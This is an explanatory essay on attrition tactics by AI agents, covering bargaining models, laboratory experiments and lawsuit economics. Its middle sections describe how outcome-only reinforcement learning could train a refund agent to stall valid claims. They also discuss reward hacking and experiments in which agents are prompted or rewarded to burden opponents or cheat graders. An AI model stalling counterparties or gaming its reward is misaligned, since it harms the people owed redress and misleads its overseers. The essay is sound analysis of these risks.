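# Attrition tactics by AI agents: winning by imposing costs on the other side

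## What it means to win by imposing costs

Attrition is a way of winning a dispute, negotiation or contest by making it take more time, effort or money than the other side can or will spend. The word comes from warfare, where an army may wear down an enemy that it cannot outmanoeuvre. Game theorists use it for a game in which both players lose more the longer they stay in, and the one who stays longer takes the prize. People have long stalled, nagged and sent each other excessive paperwork to win disputes, but software can now conduct a dispute on someone's behalf. It can write a reply for a few cents, while the person at the other end still needs a quarter of an hour to deal with it.

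An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps. It observes the situation, acts (sends a message, makes an offer, files a form), receives the response and acts again, usually without a person approving each action. Many current agents run on large language models, and developers train some of them by rewarding results. If wearing out the counterparty (the person, organisation or agent on the other side) is one way to get a good result, training might teach the agent to do it. The main question is whether this happens.

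An attrition tactic is a move that works because responding to it is costly for the counterparty, whatever the strength of the case behind it. It takes three forms:

- Delay makes the counterparty wait. An insurer keeps a valid claim "under review" while the claimant's rent falls due.
- Exhaustion makes the counterparty spend effort round after round. A buyer reopens a clause that both sides had settled, then another one.
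- Overload sends more than the counterparty can process. A company answers a request for one contract with forty thousand pages, or a program floods a server with requests.

The forms run into each other in practice, since an overloaded office soon becomes a slow one.

### An $80 refund

A firm owes a customer $80 for a faulty kettle. The firm's agent handles complaints by chat, and it asks for the receipt, then a photo, then the serial number, then the receipt again, each in a separate message. Each message costs the firm $0.05, and replying takes about $15 worth of the customer's time. The cost ratio is the counterparty's cost of answering a move divided by the cost of making it, which here is 15 / 0.05 = 300.

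The customer has dealt with this firm before and expects six rounds. At $15 each, six rounds would cost $90, $10 more than the refund, so the customer gives up a valid claim. The customer is entirely in the right on the merits, meaning how the dispute would come out if both sides could respond fully at no cost. The firm keeps the $80, and all six rounds would have cost it only $0.30.

Small changes to the numbers can determine whether the claim is worth pursuing. At five rounds the customer would spend $75 and come out $5 ahead, so it is the sixth round that makes the claim a loss. If the customer also fears a one-in-ten chance of refusal at the end, the claim is worth only $72, and five rounds are enough to make it a loss. A customer who has already sat through two of the six rounds has $60 left to spend for an $80 refund and should go on. To stop that customer, the firm has to hide how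 many rounds remain, so that after each reply there seem to be as many left as before. The firm spends least when a customer hears about the six rounds and never writes in, which also leaves no transcript to inspect.

Economists have modelled much the same incentive in complaints departments staffed by people. In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Dukes and Zhu (2019) describe a department in which the first employee can offer only limited redress, and a customer who wants more must go through extra hassle to reach a manager. They mainly find that a firm can earn more with these tiers than without them. Their model shows that hassle can be profitable, but not how often firms use it on purpose. According to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'*, the two researchers relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure practice across industries. Firms whose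 customers stay for years have reason to make redress easier, and probably raise prices to cover it, according to a University of Minnesota summary of the work. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) points out that firms with few competitors face less pressure to make redress easier and may find it worthwhile to alienate angry customers.

Legislators have started to treat the chatbot version as a problem. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The rule limits the time a customer has to spend but doesn't settle who is right about the kettle.

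The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularised a related term, "sludge". TechSpot's *Customer service is getting worse, and it may be by design* describes it as friction that discourages people from claiming benefits or contesting errors. An attrition tactic differs from sludge in that it is a move one party makes against another, while sludge is a property of a procedure and can build up unintentionally.

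### A working test

Plenty of legitimate conduct is costly to answer, so cost alone doesn't make a tactic attrition. A better test is whether the tactic would still benefit the side using it if the other side could answer at no cost in money, effort, waiting or processing capacity. In the example, a customer who could reply at no cost would answer all six requests and collect the $80, and the firm would have spent $0.30 for nothing, so the stalling benefited the firm only because of the customer's costs.

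Most hard bargaining would still work if haggling cost the other side nothing. A seller who refuses to go below $100 because someone else has offered $99 would lose nothing, since the other offer would still be there. But a seller who repeats $100 for twenty rounds because the buyer has a train to catch is relying on the buyer's limited time, and would lose that advantage if the buyer could keep haggling indefinitely.

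Deception works by making someone believe something false. If the firm's agent falsely tells the customer that the warranty ran out last month, and the customer cannot find out otherwise, the lie works even if replying takes the customer no time or money. Some lies also depend on the effort needed to check them. A false statement that takes five minutes to invent and three hours to check works partly because few people will spend the three hours, so it seems right to count it as both deception and attrition.

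A threat works through a harm beyond the burden of responding. "Drop this or we close your account" is just as frightening to a customer who can reply with no effort or expense. The exception is a threat of attrition itself, such as a threat to drag someone through the courts for years, which would be empty if litigation were no burden.

A plaintiff who submits four hundred relevant documents imposes heavy costs on the defendant, who has to read them all. But the plaintiff wins because the documents prove the claim, and would still win if the defendant could read them for free.

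The closest legal parallel comes from American competition law, which generally does not punish a company for asking the government to act against a rival, however selfish the motive, unless the petition is a "sham". In *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a petition is a sham when the company uses the governmental process itself, rather than the outcome of that process, as a weapon. The Court's standard example is a company that files frivolous objections to a competitor's licence application with no expectation of success, "simply in order to impose expense and delay". The case concerned a billboard company that had lobbied a city for zoning rules that would keep a rival out. The lobbying slowed the rival down, but the Court held that it was not a sham because the company wanted the rules.

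Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) narrowed the exception in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures*. It held that a court may consider motive only if the lawsuit is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could expect to win it. Suppose a large company brings a suit with a one-in-five chance of success, mainly to drain a small company. The suit is probably safe under the 1993 rule, because it has some chance of success. Under the working test it is partly attrition. If the defence were free, the suit would still be worth a fifth of the prize, and whatever the large company gains beyond that comes from the defendant's costs. The working test also needs no finding about motive, which makes it easier to apply to a trained program, whose "intent" is hard to establish.

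Whether a party wins by imposing costs is often a matter of degree. For example, when a firm delays paying a customer $80 and the customer loses patience and gives up, the $80 it keeps is a gain from attrition. If the firm holds the money for six months at 5% interest, it also earns $2, but this isn't a gain from attrition because the firm would earn it even from a customer who didn't mind waiting.

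The test also doesn't show whether the counterparty deserved better. Dukes and Zhu find that tiers help a firm screen out illegitimate claims as well as minor ones. Asking for a receipt passes the test because only an honest customer can produce one, even if replying is free. Deterring a cheat through hassle alone fails the test and is still attrition, though some people will think it justified against someone with a bad case.

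### How a reward for winning shapes an agent

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns points for moving a mug towards the sink and loses points for breaking it. The reward is the number that the agent is trained to increase. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its next action. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that tended to come before a high reward become more likely.

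One widely used version of the arithmetic appears in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a language model that learned to reason through problems in mathematics and programming. For each question the model produces 16 answers. A program scores each one, and training then compares each score with the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

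Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. In the first phase of this training, the score depended only on correct formatting and whether the final answer was right, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". As training went on, the model's answers grew longer and it began checking and revising its own work, though nobody had taught it to.

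The same procedure applies to the refund agent, which handles one complaint 16 times. The reward is 1 if the case closes without a payout and 0 if the firm pays. In this example, four runs score 1. In one of them, the agent found a cheap repair that the customer was happy to accept. In the other three, the customer gave up after the agent asked for the same receipt a third time. The group mean is 0.25, and each of these four runs gets the same advantage of about 1.7, while the other twelve get about −0.6. Training therefore makes both the repair and the repeated request more likely, but it reinforces the repeated request more because that tactic appeared in three of the runs that scored 1 and the repair in only one.

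A reward that counts only the outcome is the same however the agent reached it. This does less harm in mathematics, where a right answer is right no matter how long the model took to find it. In a dispute, the outcome depends partly on whether the other side decides to stop, and an agent can influence that decision without improving its case.

Dharna and colleagues use the term reward hacking for an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. For example, an agent rewarded for its score in a boat-racing game never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20 percent more than human players. The refund agent's stalling is reward hacking if the firm's managers wanted valid claims paid, but not if they were content with fewer payouts by any means.

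Indifference does not guarantee that an agent will learn attrition. The agent has to try stalling at least occasionally during training, and stalling has to work better than the alternatives. The training counterparty also has to be able to tire, because repeatedly asking for the receipt earns nothing against a scripted customer who always replies and never quits. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, can produce effective strategies. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero used it to rediscover corner openings that human players had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. But a copy has the same costs as the original, so a ratio like 300 to 1 arises only if the designers write unequal costs into the game.

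### Told, paid or discovered

An agent that stalls may have come to do so in three different ways, and reports of "AI using attrition" tend not to distinguish between them.

An AI agent may use attrition tactics because someone told it to. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025), a simulation of court proceedings, includes an agent that first picks a tactic from a list, with labels such as "delay" and "burden the opponent", and then asks a language model for a court move that fits. When the language model proposes a delaying move under the label "delay", it is following an instruction, so the move is evidence that the model can and will delay when told to.

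An agent may burden its opponent because someone rewarded it for doing so. Another agent in the same simulation was trained with reinforcement learning, and its reward rose by 0.20 for every unit of burden it added to its opponent, on top of a bonus or penalty that depended on who won. The aim of burdening the opponent was therefore built into the reward, though the particular chains of moves that resulted may well have been "emergent", as Badhe describes them.

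Alternatively, the agent may have discovered the tactic while being rewarded only for winning. Only this case answers the main question directly. Cases where the agent was told to use the tactic or rewarded for using it are still relevant, because an agent is unlikely to discover a tactic that no agent could carry out or that training could not improve.

The cases can be hard to separate. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), an experiment on programming agents that cheat their graders, varies the instructions in five steps, from a prompt asking the model to cheat whenever it can to one warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. The neutral prompt in the middle contains no judgement of cheating, but it describes the methods as things that language models have been seen to do during training. An agent that cheats under that prompt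 was not told to cheat, but it didn't have to find the method itself. A negotiation experiment whose prompt mentions that some people win by stalling would have the same weakness.

Language models complicate this further because they are trained on a great deal of text about stalling before anyone trains them to negotiate. A model that drags out a negotiation without being prompted to may just be imitating that text. To show that the reward for winning caused the stalling, a researcher would have to measure how often the model stalls before and after negotiation training, against a counterparty that loses something with each reply.

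## What bargaining theory and experiments with people predict

An agent trained on results will learn attrition only if it works. Since the 1970s, biologists and economists have studied when it does. Their simplest model is the war of attrition, in which neither player has a better claim to the prize, so which one holds out longer depends only on their costs and expectations.

### Two equal opponents

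In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) used the war of attrition game to study animals that settle disputes by displaying at each other until one leaves. The same reasoning applies to money, for example when two sides each pay $10 a day to compete for a prize worth $100.

A stable plan has to be unpredictable, because no fixed plan can last. If everyone planned to quit after four days, a player who stayed an hour longer would win every time, so players would plan to stay longer. Once the usual plan passed five days, each player would pay more than $50 for an even chance at $100 and would do better to quit at the start.

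To find out how unpredictable, suppose the opponent quits at a rate of λ a day. Staying in for one more short moment, dt, costs 10 × dt dollars and brings a λ × dt chance of winning $100. The two balance when

λ × 100 = 10, so λ = 0.1 a day.

If the opponent quit at a rate above 0.1 a day, a player would do best never to leave, and if the opponent quit more slowly, the player would do best to leave now. A player is willing to do either only when the opponent's rate is exactly 0.1, so in equilibrium both players quit at that rate. Their combined rate is 0.2 a day, so the fight lasts five days on average. Each player spends an average of $50, and together they spend an average of $100, the whole value of the prize.

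Maynard Smith also showed that this behaviour is stable under natural selection, because no newcomer with a fixed waiting time could spread through a population that behaves this way. In 1978, Bishop and Cannings extended the game to costs that do not rise steadily with time and found similar results.

The quitting rate stays the same however long the fight has lasted. Two players who have already fought for eight days can still expect five more, because the money they have spent is gone whatever they do next. Players also gain nothing by showing how long they intend to stay. An opponent who learns that a player will leave soon can wait, and a claim of endless endurance is unconvincing because any player could make it. Maynard Smith pointed to an earlier study of Siamese fighting fish, in which eventual winners and losers behaved much alike until close to the end.

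Equal opponents can avoid the waste if they share a convention. Suppose both can see who arrived first, and everyone follows the rule that the later arrival leaves. Every contest then ends at once, and each player wins half the time without wasting anything. The rule is stable even when arriving first has nothing to do with how long a player can hold out.

### When one side pays less

If one side pays $1 a day and the other pays $10, the balancing argument implies that the $1 side usually loses, though most people would expect it to win. To keep the $10 side indifferent between staying and quitting, the $1 side must quit at a rate of 10/100 = 0.1 a day. To keep the $1 side indifferent, the $10 side must quit at a rate of only 1/100 = 0.01 a day. The $1 side therefore quits ten times as fast and loses about 91% of the time.

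With the numbers from the kettle dispute, this equilibrium gives an absurd result. The prize is $80 and each round costs the firm $0.05 and the customer $15, yet the firm's agent would give up first in more than 99% of disputes. This follows correctly from the mathematics, because each side quits at the rate that keeps its opponent undecided between quitting and continuing, and that rate depends on the opponent's cost per round rather than its own.

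Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this equilibrium "quirky" and notes that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson objected to it in 1989, arguing that the weaker player should concede immediately. The game does have equilibria like that, in which one side plans to stay forever and the other, knowing this, does best to leave at once. The side that stays then pays nothing. But either side can take either role. The $10 side could threaten to stay forever, and the threat would cost it nothing as long as the $1 side believed it and left.

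If each player knows only its own stakes and costs, and the two look alike from outside, there is an equilibrium in which players with more to gain plan to stay longer, so the stronger player wins. But Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that a range of lopsided equilibria remains, even when the only visible difference between the players doesn't affect what they gain or lose.

A small chance that a player really will never quit removes the unwanted equilibria. A player who plans to stay forever then risks endless losses, because the opponent may never quit either. Myatt adds such a chance to the game and shrinks it towards zero. In the limit, the player who looks weaker beforehand almost always leaves at once, even if that player values the prize more. With a larger chance, the exit is quick but not instant. Myatt points out that this gives players a reason to invest in seeming strong. A firm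 in this position would want customers to believe that its chatbot never gives in, whether or not that is true.

### Stubborn bargainers

In real disputes people usually argue over how to divide something, and they can change their demands. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) shows how a war of attrition can arise in these disputes too. In its model, each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type who makes one demand and never accepts less. Everyone else can pretend to be stubborn. A party that reveals it isn't stubborn ends up accepting the other side's demand almost immediately, so each waits for the other to give in.

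Suppose two parties are dividing $100 and each demands $60. The patient party loses 1% of a deal's value each day it waits, and the impatient party loses 10%. Each has a 1% chance of being stubborn.

1. If the impatient party gives in, it gets $40, so a day's wait costs it about $4. If the patient party gives in instead, the impatient party gets $20 more. It is in balance when the patient party gives in at a rate of 4/20 = 0.2 a day.
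2. A day's wait costs the patient party about $0.40, so by the same reasoning the impatient party gives in at 0.02 a day. This is the awkward result again, with the patient party cracking ten times as fast.
3. Flexible parties gradually give in, so a party that has held out for a long time is increasingly likely to be stubborn. At these rates, everyone would be sure that the patient party was stubborn after 23 days, but it would take 230 days to be sure about the impatient one.
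4. Those two dates have to coincide. Otherwise the impatient party would give in on day 23, when it became sure that its opponent was stubborn. The patient party would see this coming and would stop conceding just before that day, which contradicts the steady rate in step 1.
5. The dates can only coincide if the impatient party usually gives in at the very start. If it doesn't, the patient party already has good reason to think it stubborn.

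With these numbers, the chance of this immediate surrender is about 98%, according to a formula in Levin's lecture notes on the model, *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006). In those cases the patient party gets its $60 on the first day. The slow fight in steps 1 and 2 happens only in the remaining 2%.

A reputation for stubbornness can make up for impatience, but only if it is strong. In this example, the impatient party would be evenly matched with the patient one only if its opponent thought it 63% likely to be stubborn, compared with 1% for the patient party.

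Abreu and Gul also let the chance that either party is stubborn shrink towards zero, and let the parties choose from many possible demands. Delay then disappears, and the parties divide the money in inverse proportion to their impatience. If the money loses 1% of its value per day of delay for one party and 10% for the other, the more patient party gets 10/11, or about 91%.

People do seem to pretend to be stubborn in this way. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in a laboratory experiment that included stubborn types, and found that participants imitated them.

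### Patience that pays without delay

The economist Ariel Rubinstein had reached a similar division in 1982 with a model that had no stubborn types. Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum, which loses value to each of them with every round they wait. A discount factor measures each player's patience. A player with a factor of 0.99 values a dollar received one round later at 99 cents today, and a player with a factor of 0.90 values it at 90 cents.

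Call the players' discount factors d1 and d2. Let x be the share player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 1 has to offer player 2 just enough to make waiting pointless, which is d2 × y. Player 2 in turn has to offer d1 × x. So

x = 1 − d2 × y and y = 1 − d1 × x,

which together give

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

With d1 = 0.99 and d2 = 0.90, the patient player gets 0.10/0.109, or about 92%. If the impatient player proposes first, the patient player still gets about 91%. If both players had a factor of 0.90, they would split the sum 53 to 47 in favour of whoever proposed first.

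In the Rubinstein bargaining model, the players agree on the first offer because any deal they could reach tomorrow would be worth more to both of them today (Game Theory 101, *Rubinstein Bargaining*). The threat of waiting determines the split, even though neither player actually waits.

Searching records of what agents do for repeated demands and slow replies would miss attrition in a negotiation that consisted of one offer and one acceptance, even if the accepting side gave up 92% of the value because it would lose too much by waiting another round. A better check is to change how much the counterparty loses by waiting and see whether the terms change. If the impatient player's discount factor rose from 0.90 to 0.99, the first proposer's share would fall from 92% to about 50%.

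Immediate agreement depends on Rubinstein's assumptions. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* replaces the fixed cost of disagreement with a game that the players keep playing until they settle. For example, a union and an employer might each decide every week how much trouble to cause. If the players are patient enough, delay is then possible even when both are fully rational and know everything about each other.

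A person may also refuse a 92–8 split out of resentment. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, a laboratory study with unequal discount factors, found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. People's behaviour departed from a simple model of gradual adjustment, and to explain the gap the researchers had to add a bias towards refusing unequal offers.

### What people do in the laboratory

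*War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) is the most direct test of whether the side with lower costs wins. In the experiment, 190 people each played 20 rounds as firms in a market with room for only one. While two firms shared the market, each took in 100 points a second, and once one left for good, the other took in 400. Each player's running cost was drawn from between 95 and 405 points a second in half of the sessions and from between 40 and 460 in the rest. Players knew the range and their own cost, but not their opponent's. Each second also carried a 1% chance of ending the round, which gave players a reason to be impatient.

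In the second half of each session, the player with the higher cost left first in 76% of pairs, and the player with the lower cost left first in 18%. In the other 6%, the round ended before anyone left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost player left first nearly every time. The median exit time matched the theoretical prediction exactly, which is surprising because calculating it requires solving a differential equation. The results were the same whether the researchers presented the costs as losses from staying or as income that players gave up by staying.

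These results fit the common-sense view that the side with the lower cost of holding out usually wins, and they count against the equilibrium in which that side quits faster. They don't show how often a side with lower costs beats a side with a better case, because neither player had a case to make.

Some people give up even sooner than theory predicts. In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) studied 282 participants, most of whom fought in pairs for a prize of 100 points while a clock showed their costs rising. In the treatments the researchers compared directly, these players spent about 21% less in total than the equilibrium amount. When players instead wrote down in advance how long they would hold out, they spent about 11% less in total than predicted. Most participants also reacted less to their own costs than theory predicts, and 24 rounds of practice did not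 bring them closer to the theory. Risk aversion is one possible explanation, since it makes people give up sooner in the researchers' model.

People tend to spend more than theory predicts in an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder wins but everyone pays what they bid. In *All-pay auctions* (Gneezy and Smorodinsky, 2006), 120 students bid for 100 points in groups of 4, 8 or 12 over ten rounds. A group of fully rational players would spend about 100 points per round on average, but the students spent more than 100 in 141 of the 150 rounds. Groups of 12 spent an average of 490 in the first round and still spent 240 in the last. Only four of the 120 students made a profit, and 102 lost money.

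In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described a more familiar version, the dollar auction. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. Suppose the bids stand at 95 cents and $1. The lower bidder can stop and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the other bidder stops. Raising the bid risks another 10 cents for a chance at a dollar, so it is worthwhile if the other bidder is more than 10% likely to stop. The same calculation applies at $5, so both bidders can keep raising long after their bids exceed the value of the dollar.

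The difference may come partly from whether people watch their costs build up. *Playing the field in all-pay auctions* let participants adjust their bids continuously and see the results almost at once, and found bids below the equilibrium instead of above it. That would help explain why Hörisch and Kirchkamp's players gave up early against a running clock, although Oprea and colleagues' players also decided in real time and their exits were close to the prediction. A firm that relies on wearing people out cannot assume that they will all quit when quitting would leave them better off, since some customers will spend $200 worth of time on an $80 refund.

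### Deadlines

A deadline limits how long patience is useful. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* studies negotiators who may be stubborn and can threaten to walk away unless the other side accepts their demand. Letting one player set a deadline leads to a single, efficient deal and shifts bargaining power towards that player.

In a 1998 meta-analysis of negotiation experiments, Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne found that people under high time pressure conceded more and were more likely to agree. The psychologist Don Moore found that negotiators with a final deadline get better results when the other side knows about it, even though they expect the deadline to hurt them and prefer to keep it secret. A final deadline ends the talks for both sides, and an opponent who doesn't know about it goes on conceding slowly and may run out of time.

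By the same logic, someone bargaining with a tireless program could cancel much of its advantage by announcing a real deadline, if the program's owner wants a deal. In the kettle dispute, the firm doesn't want one. It already has the $80, so if the customer says the conversation must end at five, the firm's agent only has to keep asking for receipts until then. The outcome depends heavily on who keeps the money if there is no agreement. A plaintiff with a weak case doesn't have the money, so they have to make the defendant willing to pay to end the dispute, as in a nuisance suit.

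### When one side is software

If a program could wait forever at no cost, it would get almost everything in the bargaining models. Setting d1, the first proposer's discount factor, to 1 in Rubinstein's formula gives that proposer 100%, however patient the opponent is, as long as the opponent loses something by waiting. In Abreu and Gul's model, as one party's impatience falls towards zero, it almost always makes the greediest demand available, and a flexible opponent almost always gives in at the start. The simple war of attrition stops making sense when one side has no costs, because a person could keep that opponent indifferent between waiting and quitting only by never quitting. Maynard Smith assumed that a long contest hurts both sides, since otherwise nothing would settle it.

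A company can run an AI agent cheaply and still lose money by waiting. A manufacturer whose agent is haggling over a spare part may pay a few cents per message while an idle production line costs it thousands of dollars an hour. The discount factor in Rubinstein's model is therefore the manufacturer's, since it bears the cost of waiting. Automation makes it cheap to exhaust or overload a counterparty with messages, but how long the owner can wait depends on its business. The war of attrition model combines the costs of messaging and waiting into one daily figure, so anyone applying it to an AI agent has to work out whose costs that figure includes.

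The models also assume that continuing is equally burdensome for a person throughout a dispute. A tired claimant probably finds the tenth request for a receipt harder to answer than the first. The laboratory studies provide little evidence about this because a refund dispute can run for weeks, while Hörisch and Kirchkamp's sessions took about 75 minutes and those of Oprea and colleagues took no longer. The program's tenth message can also be as prompt and polite as its first, so the customer gets no hint that the program is about to give in. Maynard Smith expected successful animals to give no such hint either.

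A customer also can't easily tell how patient a program is. In Rubinstein's model the players know each other's discount factors, and in Abreu and Gul's they know the odds that they are facing a stubborn type. A customer talking to a chatbot may not know whether it is allowed to pay, or whether it will escalate the case after three rounds or never. Myatt's result seems most relevant here, because a customer who merely assumes that the machine is tireless may leave at once. A program that really has no authority to concede is also a stubborn type in Abreu and Gul's sense, and its owner can make that known.

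All of this changes if the customer also has an agent. Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, considers the possibility that AI will make negotiation so cheap and transparent that both sides quickly split the difference. He thinks it more likely that large businesses will have better tools and more data, and will use them to shift the range of possible deals in their favour. His main example is a chatbot that Walmart used to renegotiate terms with suppliers. It reached agreement with 64% of participating suppliers and saved an average of 1.5%. But the suppliers chose from a scripted menu offered by a dominant buyer, and nothing in his account suggests the chatbot wore them down.

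Giving both sides cheap agents would not necessarily reduce the waste, either. Suppose two programs fight over $80 and each pays $0.05 a round. In the symmetric equilibrium, they would fight for 800 rounds on average and spend $40 each, again using up the whole prize. A lower cost per round makes the fight longer but leaves the average total cost unchanged. Real agents might settle at once, and experiments are needed to find out whether language models drag out negotiations with each other.

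An agent doesn't need to work any of this out to learn attrition tactics in training. In Maynard Smith's model of animal contests, strategies spread simply because they bring better results, which is roughly how a reward for winning shapes a policy. However, his symmetric contest is between opponents who lose equally by waiting, and their average gain from fighting is zero. An agent trained by self-play is in much the same position, so it may have little to gain from learning to outlast its opponent. An agent trained against counterparties who lose more by waiting than it does has much more to gain, so the models give developers reason to expect attrition there first, possibly in the form of better terms on the opening offer.

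## What lawsuits show about pressure through cost

Lawsuits are a good test of these predictions because court rules let one side force the other to spend money. Anyone can file a claim for a small fee, and a defendant who ignores it usually loses by default. In a nuisance suit, the plaintiff would never take the case to trial but hopes the defendant will pay to settle it.

### Paying to make a weak case go away

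Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, explain why this works even when the defendant knows the case is weak. In their example, a plaintiff pays $25 to file a claim for $1,000. Both sides agree that the claim has a 1% chance at trial, so it is worth $10, and a trial would cost the plaintiff another $100. The plaintiff offers to settle for $180. The defendant can:

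- pay the $180;
- ignore the claim and lose $1,000 by default;
- spend $200 on a defence, at which point the plaintiff gives up.

Paying is the cheapest option, and the defendant would accept any demand up to $200. The plaintiff can therefore make up to $175 from a claim worth $10. The cost ratio is only 8, compared with 300 in the kettle dispute.

A stronger case brings a larger settlement, but the cost of defence still adds to it. Suppose the plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning the $1,000 and would spend $250 on a trial. This plaintiff really would go to trial, and the defendant would pay up to $900 to prevent it. Of that, $700 is the expected judgment and $200 is the cost of defence. By the working test, only the $200 is a gain from attrition.

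The same pressure helps people whose claims are good but too small to litigate. A 70% chance of winning $300 is worth $210, which doesn't justify a $250 trial. The defendant could ignore this plaintiff if defending were free, but defending costs $200, so the plaintiff can settle for up to that amount, close to the claim's $210 value. Any reform that stops nuisance suits by removing this pressure will also take money from plaintiffs like this one.

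A defendant who faces many similar suits has some protection. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine 1,000 nuisance suits that share $20,000 of preparation and need another $50 of work each. Each suit then costs $70 to defend, so no plaintiff can demand more than that, and anyone who would have to spend more than $70 on filing doesn't sue. The defendant might also refuse to settle early cases to seem tough, much as flexible bargainers pretend to be stubborn in Abreu and Gul's model.

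### Threats that cost more than the prize

In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, the defendant has to spend money before the plaintiff faces the cost of a trial. When both sides have to spend at the same time, as they often do, it is less obvious why a defendant would believe a threat to sue at a loss. In *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, Bebchuk (1996) bases his explanation on the fact that the costs of a lawsuit arrive gradually.

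In his example, the expected judgment is 100 and each side's costs are 140. If the plaintiff had to spend the 140 all at once, suing would lose 40, so the defendant could safely offer nothing. Now split the costs into two stages of 70, with a chance to settle before each. It is easiest to start from the end:

1. Suppose both sides have already paid for the first stage. That money is gone, so the plaintiff can spend 70 to win 100 and will go on. The defendant expects to pay the judgment of 100 plus another 70 in costs. Both sides prefer any settlement between 30 and 170 to continuing. If they have equal bargaining power, they settle for 100 on average.
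2. Before the first stage, the plaintiff knows that spending 70 will lead to a settlement of 100. Starting the suit is therefore worth 30, so that threat is credible too. The defendant again expects to pay 170 without a deal, and the case settles for about 100 before either side has spent anything.

Litigating the whole case would still cost the plaintiff 140 to win 100, but the plaintiff only ever has to commit to spending the next 70. With equal costs and equal bargaining power, the threat to sue stays credible over any number of stages, as long as each stage costs less than the expected judgment. A plaintiff with a case worth 100 could credibly threaten to spend 1,000 if the spending came in eleven equal steps of about 91. *On Divisibility and Credibility* (Bebchuk, 1996), a companion paper, found that dividing costs further may help the plaintiff and can never hurt.

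The plaintiff in this example gets no more than the case is worth, but the settlement still depends on attrition. If the defendant had no costs, the parties would settle before the second stage for between 30 and 100, or 65 on average. The plaintiff would have to spend 70 to get that far, so it would drop the case. If the defendant's costs were twice the plaintiff's, at 140 per stage, the case would settle for 170.

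Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, object that Bebchuk's result depends on the unrealistic assumption that one side, chosen at random, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at each stage. In a real negotiation, the defendant can answer every demand before the second stage with an offer of 30. The plaintiff can't do better by litigating, so the defendant has no reason to offer more. A plaintiff who expects only 30 won't spend 70 on the first stage, so the original threat isn't credible.

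Schwartz and Wickelgren argue that defendants can use the same tactic successfully. Suppose a plaintiff has a claim worth 200, and the defendant could raise a defence that costs each side 140 and reduces the claim's value to 100. If the defendant had to spend the 140 at once, the defence would not be worth raising. Split into two stages, it becomes a credible threat:

- At the second stage, the defendant would spend 70 to save 100. The plaintiff would have to spend 70 to win 100, so would accept 30.
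- At the first stage, the defendant would therefore spend 70 to reduce the payment from 200 to 30. The plaintiff would have to spend 70 to receive 30, and so drops the claim at the start.

The defendant has the advantage because it keeps the money while the parties talk, as the firm did in the kettle dispute. This suggests that an agent for a company that owes money may gain more from dragging out a dispute than an agent for a claimant.

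But claimants have other ways to make a money-losing suit credible. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) lists several, including private information about the case, a reputation for going to trial and certain fee arrangements with lawyers. Rasmusen (1998) points out that a plaintiff who pays in-house lawyers a flat salary has already covered most of the cost of suing, provided the lawyers have no more valuable work to do. A flat-rate subscription to software that drafts legal documents could have a similar effect, because each further filing would cost the user almost nothing and the next step would nearly always seem worth taking.

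### Demands for documents

In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other, a one-page request can require weeks of searching. Rosenberg and Shavell expected that a party able to impose such costs could bargain for a better settlement. Litigation is expensive enough for this to matter. Hannaford-Agor's *Benefits and Costs of Civil Justice Reform* gives median litigation costs in the United States ranging from $43,238 for a car accident case to $122,140 for a malpractice case.

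Many American lawyers think that costs distort outcomes. In a survey by the American Bar Association's Section of Litigation, its branch for trial lawyers, 83% believed that cost forces parties to settle cases that should not be settled on the merits, and 51% believed that lawyers commonly abuse discovery. These are opinions, and they vary with whom the lawyers represent. Overall, 82% thought discovery was too expensive, but only 61% of plaintiffs' lawyers did.

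Lawyers also disagree about how much discovery should cost. The median answer in the ABA survey was 50% of litigation costs. In the *FJC Civil Rules Survey*, run by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, the median answer to a similar question was 33% among plaintiffs' lawyers and 40% among defendants' lawyers. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel* (2019) asked similar questions ten years later but received only 91 responses, too few to support conclusions.

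Surveys like these can't separate requests meant to burden the other side from requests meant to find evidence, and a single request often does both. An injured customer may be unable to prove that a product was defective without the manufacturer's internal records. Strict limits on discovery would save the manufacturer some money but would also favour whichever side already had the evidence.

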